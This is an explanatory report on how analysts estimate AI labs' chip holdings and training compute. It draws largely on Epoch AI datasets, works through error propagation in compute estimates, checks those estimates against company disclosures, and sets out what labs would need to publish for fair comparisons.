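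Epoch counts chips as "used" by a lab if they are available to it, even if they sit idle. It excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%.

Epoch AI keeps separate datasets for these stages. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) announced the ownership dataset in April, and the dataset on users followed in September. By September 2026, Epoch's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites, which together had an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

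| Dataset | What it counts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Chip Sales | Chips that makers have sold or delivered | Revenue and prices |
| AI Chip Owners | Chips each company owns, including those it rents out | Sales, divided among customers |
| AI Chip Users | Chips available to each leading developer, owned or rented | Power, spending and company statements |
| AI Data Centers | Chips at particular sites | Satellite images and company statements |

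In its ownership data, Epoch AI doesn't explicitly model chips smuggled into China, and it credits every TPU to Google, although Broadcom plans to sell some directly to Anthropic and others.

### The leading developers

The latest estimates for individual developers are for December 2025. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, in H100e.

| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
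| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 635,000 (587,000–787,000) |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 615,000 for SpaceXAI in December 2025. It concludes that OpenAI may have narrowly led DeepMind, that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, and that SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

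SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because the company has stated how many chips it has. The widest intervals belong to DeepMind and Meta's lab, whose parent companies own huge numbers of chips but don't say how many go to the labs. Meta also uses AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and Epoch estimates the lab's share of Meta's chips at 33% to 81%.

These figures are a year old, and the fleets have grown quickly since, so the order in the table may well have changed. By mid-2026, SpaceXAI had rented out Colossus 1, which gave Anthropic another 280,000 H100e and left SpaceXAI with around 1.1 million for its own use. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 total.

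### Company announcements

Meta forecast that it would have 600,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2024. For a fleet of A100s and H100s, the total depends heavily on which chips are counted and very little on the number format used to compare them. Epoch AI's median estimates for that date are 603,000 for the Nvidia chips Meta owned, 829,000 with its AMD chips included, 562,000 for the chips that were running and 248,000 for those its AI researchers used. Treating the forecast as the computing power behind Meta's language models would therefore have overstated that power by a factor of more than two.

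In July 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X that xAI, now SpaceXAI, aimed to have 50 million H100-equivalents online within five years. At the time, its Colossus data center had about 276,000. Musk didn't name a number format, so the number of chips needed depends on which speeds are compared. With Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, the goal would take 12.4 million chips by 16-bit speed, 5.7 million by 8-bit speed, or 2.8 million if Rubin's FP4 speed is compared with the H100's FP8 speed.

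More recent announcements tend to give compute in gigawatts or numbers of chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms plan to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The article describes only the first gigawatt, for Anthropic, as underway.

Converting planned gigawatts to compute requires guessing which chips the sites will use. At the GB200 site's rate, 20 gigawatts would be about 20 million H100e. At Nvidia's estimate of 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts, it would be about 70 million H100e. The sites will presumably use chips that Broadcom helped design, so perhaps neither rate applies.

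### The world total

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100e, with a combined rated power of over 10 gigawatts. The latest total with a stated date comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), which estimated that makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025.

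Epoch puts sales through September 2025 at about 16 million, so the January figure probably reflects the total that autumn, and the difference doesn't mean that the total grew by a third in four months. Not all of the 20 million chips were running. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were in operation at the end of 2025, and if they take six months, about 12 million were.

The delay between a chip's sale and its installation affects estimates of the leading developers' share of computing power. The median estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 31% of the computing power of all chips sold by then, which understates the labs' share of what was running because some of those chips had not yet been installed. Their share is 38% if installation takes three months and 51% if it takes six. Epoch thinks the five labs probably had less than half of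 the computing power in operation.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter rose roughly sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, but has grown more slowly since 2024, at 2.5x a year. If the total stock keeps growing at the 2.6-fold annual rate that Li measured, it will rise from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 to about 50 million by the end of 2026.

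Growth may have slowed a little further within that period, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and buyers may have been between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026. A Rubin GPU counts as 3.5 Blackwell GPUs when compute is measured by 8-bit speed, so the world total could soon rise faster even if Nvidia sells no more chips than before.

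## Why estimates of companies' training runs go wrong

To get from a company's chips to the compute of one model, an analyst multiplies five quantities:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{share given to the run} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization}$$

The peak speed depends on the number format. For Anthropic at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.19 million H100e. Suppose a tenth of those chips trained one model for 100 days in BF16, at 40% of peak:

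$$1.19\times10^{6} \times 0.1 \times 8.64\times10^{6} \times 9.89\times10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 4.1\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

These inputs are all ordinary, but the result is far too high for most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that most of them took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP and that public estimates have typically been too high.

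### The share given to final runs

The share of a company's computing power that goes to a particular training run is probably the hardest input to estimate from outside. The same chips also serve customers, run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models that the company never releases. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), and that R&D got a larger share in 2024.

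Most R&D compute doesn't go into released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of their models' final training runs.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
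| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong. The OpenAI figure is less certain because it comes from press reports of investor documents, and Epoch AI had to guess that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years.

The final runs' costs are estimates for all three companies. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu also seem to have combined speeds from two versions of the same chip. Their BF16 speed matches the SXM module, but their FP8 speed of 1,513 teraFLOP/s matches the slower PCIe card. This would make their cost estimate for MiniMax-M2 about 30% too high.

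These figures are final runs' shares of spending. Their shares of operations are probably higher, because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do. If final runs took 10% of the spending at 35% utilization and everything else ran at 20%, final runs would account for about 16% of the operations.

A run's share of a company's yearly compute spending also differs from the share of the company's chips that it uses while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024. OpenAI had perhaps 200,000 H100 equivalents in the middle of that year, so the run used between a fifth and a half of them. The run cost about $390 million at the middle of Epoch's ranges for chips, days and price, or 8% of the year's spending on R&D compute. Applying that 8% to OpenAI's total chips would give 16,000 chips for the run, about a quarter of the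 likely number.

The final run's share of R&D compute can also change quickly. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to grow from about $5 billion to $9 billion in the meantime. Scaling GPT-4.5's compute with the budget would have predicted an increase instead of a decrease.

A single training run can now be a small part of Anthropic's compute spending. Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilization would take 70 million H100-hours. At $2 per H100-hour, it would cost $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending.

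### How the errors combine

If an analyst knows the number of chips within a factor of 1.5, the true number lies between two thirds of the estimate and 1.5 times the estimate. The table gives similar factors for the other inputs and compares them with published ranges.

| Input | Assumed factor | Published range, as a factor either way |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.6 for the five labs Epoch AI covers |
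| Share | 1.7 | 1.5 for the spread between OpenAI and MiniMax |
| Utilization | 1.5 | 1.5 for the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume in pretraining |
| Duration | 1.4 | 1.35 for Epoch AI's 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5 |

If all four errors went the same way, the estimate would be off by a factor of 5.4. Independent errors usually offset each other in part. Because the inputs are multiplied, the errors add up as logarithms, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

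$$\sqrt{(\ln 1.5)^2 + (\ln 1.7)^2 + (\ln 1.5)^2 + (\ln 1.4)^2} \approx 0.85, \qquad e^{0.85} \approx 2.3$$

An estimate of $10^{26}$ FLOP would then mean anything from about $4.3\times10^{25}$ to $2.3\times10^{26}$. A comparison of two companies has two such errors, so the logarithm grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$:

$$e^{0.85 \times \sqrt{2}} \approx 3.3$$

If the assumed factors are 90% ranges and one company seems to have used twice as much compute as another, there is still about a one in six chance that the first company used less.

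Not knowing the number format adds further error. Mistaking an FP8 run for a BF16 one halves the estimate on H100s and would make it 4.4 times too low on Rubin chips. Compute for the reinforcement learning part of a run is even harder to estimate. Denain and Wu give its utilization as 5–20% in their text and 1–10% in their appendix, and the second range alone leaves the estimate uncertain by a factor of about 3 in either direction.

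Errors that push both companies' estimates in the same direction cancel in the ratio of the two estimates, as utilization errors do for two similar Nvidia clusters. The table shows how much the error in the ratio shrinks as the estimates have more errors fully in common.

| Errors the two companies share | Error in the ratio, either way |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 |
| Utilization | 2.9 |
| Utilization and duration | 2.6 |
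| Utilization, duration and share | 1.8 |

Denain and Wu make a similar assumption in their simulation, which draws a single utilization and a single price and applies them to every model, because they reason that both depend mostly on market-wide conditions. Errors shared across models cancel when one estimate is divided by another, but when an analyst adds up several runs at one company, they all push the total in the same direction instead of averaging out.

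Errors in the assumed share of compute that goes to final training runs are less likely to cancel when two companies are compared. A company that follows the leaders can copy what worked and skip many experiments, so it might put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's figures fit that idea but Z.ai's don't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it. Some errors move two estimates in opposite directions. For example, an analyst who credits a rented data center to its owner overestimates the owner's fleet and underestimates the tenant's.

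Epoch AI's database of models has wider error bands than the example. Each record has one of three labels, for a 90% range of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4 has the widest range because Epoch's compute estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. The label reflects whichever of compute, model size and data is least certain, so a compute estimate may be more certain than its label indicates. If two compute estimates are each accurate to within a factor of 10 and their errors are independent, their ratio is accurate only to within a factor of about 26.

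### Where disclosure has tested the estimates

In early 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization in BF16, $20 million to $50 million buys $1.4\times10^{25}$ to $3.6\times10^{25}$ FLOP.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the cost of the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet in almost the same terms. Epoch AI estimates that model at $3.6\times10^{25}$ FLOP and marks the figure as low-precision. The estimate is at the top of the range that the cost implies, so it may be somewhat high, but not by a factor of ten.

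Epoch inferred that figure from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate other models' compute from their scores. The method assumes that a developer gets about as much capability from each operation as the developers of the known models. If Anthropic had better training methods, Epoch would overestimate its models' compute. Epoch tries to limit this error by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency, but an outsider can't easily tell how efficient a secret method is.

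The December 2026 disclosure is a harder test. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on X, and that many of the models used considerably less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates training runs from outside, revised his guess for the Opus 4 models.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
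|---|---|---|
| H100s, or equivalent | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Compute, by the usual formula | $3.0\times10^{26}$ FLOP | $7.3\times10^{25}$ FLOP |

The two guesses differ by a factor of about 4, whether compute is calculated from the hardware or from the model. The new guess assumes half as many chips running at half the speed, which do a quarter of the work in the same time. It also assumes a smaller model trained on fewer tokens per parameter, which needs about a quarter of the operations. The earlier guess was therefore internally consistent but wrong. Nesov had chosen FP8 partly because Nvidia designed Rubin around it, and had inferred the model's size from what Anthropic was likely to earn per token. The new guess is only one of many that fit, because one can't tell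 from an upper limit on FLOP which input was wrong.

Kaplan's statement covers most but not all of the year's Claude models, so some runs could have been larger. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded $10^{26}$ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 may have too. He also suspects that one of the smaller models learned partly from a larger one, whose training compute may not be counted in the smaller model's total.

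If public estimates of the compute used to train Claude were typically too high, their errors weren't independent. Outsiders read each other's work and make similar assumptions about chips and number formats, so averaging their estimates wouldn't have removed the error. The error would cancel in a comparison with OpenAI only if outsiders had overestimated OpenAI's training runs by about as much, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

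No comparable test exists for Grok 4, released by xAI (now SpaceXAI) in July 2025. Epoch AI lists it at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, the largest known run up to then, in a summary that gives no derivation. The estimate can be roughly checked against xAI's Colossus data center, which had about 276,000 H100e in June 2025. A run of that size would have taken 53 days on the whole site at 40% utilization in BF16, or 170 days on half the site at 25%. The estimate is therefore possible, but a figure half as large would pass the same check.

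Epoch's highest estimate is now for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about $9.4\times10^{26}$ FLOP, according to Our World in Data. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic's absence from the top seven fits Kaplan's statement, but it could also reflect missing data. About half of the 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

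### Equal compute, unequal capability

Even perfect estimates of compute would not rank models by capability. Kaplan compares models by their loss at the end of pretraining, before any reinforcement learning, and by an index that combines many capability tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
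|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text and almost certainly took more compute than o3, but it scored well below o3. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's chips and training duration imply $1.2\times10^{26}$ to $5.6\times10^{26}$ FLOP at 40% utilization in BF16. Epoch puts GPT-4o at $1\times10^{25}$ to $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP and assumes that the reasoning models built on it, including an early version of o3, added at most 30%, for a maximum of $6.5\times10^{25}$. The o3 that OpenAI later released may have used more, but it would have needed about twice that maximum to match the lowest estimate for GPT-4.5.

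Anthropic's models show the same thing with less guesswork about the company. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Most of the improvement presumably came from what Anthropic did after pretraining. (Loss can't be compared between Anthropic and OpenAI, because each company measures it on its own code.)

Pretraining methods differ too. Nesov guesses that techniques introduced in 2026 help about as much as tripling the compute, so a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP could match an older one of $3\times10^{26}$. This factor of three is about as large as the error in the estimated ratio of two companies' compute, so an outsider can't tell from two equally good models whether the companies used equal compute or one had better methods. DeepSeek is the best-known case. Epoch AI notes that it came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of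 the training compute.

Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments use compute. A company with many chips can use most of them for experiments and need only a modest final training run. Its total R&D compute may therefore be a better guide to its prospects than the size of its largest run.

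### Why estimators still publish

Estimates with wide intervals can still show which of two training runs is larger when the difference is big enough. If one company's run appears to be ten times the size of another's, and that ratio could be off by a factor of 3.3 either way, the run is between 3 and 33 times as large. Gaps of that size are common outside the leading group. Epoch AI finds that in a single year Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

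Long-term trends are even more robust. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest training runs has grown 4.2x a year since 2018, and the result barely changes whether the analysis uses the top 5, 10 or 15 models. Combining the separate trends in chip speed, number of chips and training time gives 4.3x a year for the models with all three figures. That check leaves out utilization because only 22 of the models had an estimate for it.

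At 4.2x a year, compute grows about 5,500-fold in six years, so a threefold error is small by comparison. If all the estimates were three times too high, the calculated growth rate would still be correct. An error that grows over time is more worrying. If only the newest estimates are three times too high, true growth over the six years was 3.5x a year. Kaplan's disclosure makes such an overestimate more plausible for Anthropic, though other companies had the largest runs.

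This is a good defense of the database as a record of the industry, but a weaker defense of any ranking of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by their latest runs. Epoch AI acknowledges some guesswork in the ranges it enters into its models of each lab's compute, so the intervals may also be too narrow.

### What companies would have to publish

For a fair comparison of two runs, both companies would need to disclose:

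1. The total number of operations, separately for pretraining and reinforcement learning, including the answers the model generated during training.
2. The chip-hours, by type and version of chip, with the time lost to faults.
3. The number formats, the share of the arithmetic in each, and the peak speed behind any utilization figure.
4. The active parameters and training tokens, so that outsiders can check the total.
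5. Any compute inherited from teacher models, synthetic data or an earlier base model.
6. The company's total compute over the same months, divided among final runs, other research and serving customers.

Some items reduce the error much more than others. In the example above, learning the exact share would reduce the error in one estimate only from 2.3 to 1.9. Chip-hours would replace the number of chips, the share and the duration at once, leaving only the 1.5 for utilization. Knowing the numbers of parameters and tokens would remove most of the remaining error, which is why outsiders can check Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Reflection's Beam so closely. Those two numbers are also what companies most want to hide from competitors.

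An auditor could check the figures without publishing them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the chip type, hours and purpose of every job on its chips, and publish totals weighted by chip type. They want to verify a slowdown in AI research, so they expect companies to have reasons to cheat. They consider the basic version too easy to evade, but argue that stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%.

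In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how it allocates its compute and a plan to give outside evaluators access to internal data. The snapshot covers the last item on the list, but outsiders would still need the chip-hours or operations of each run to compare a Claude model with a GPT model.
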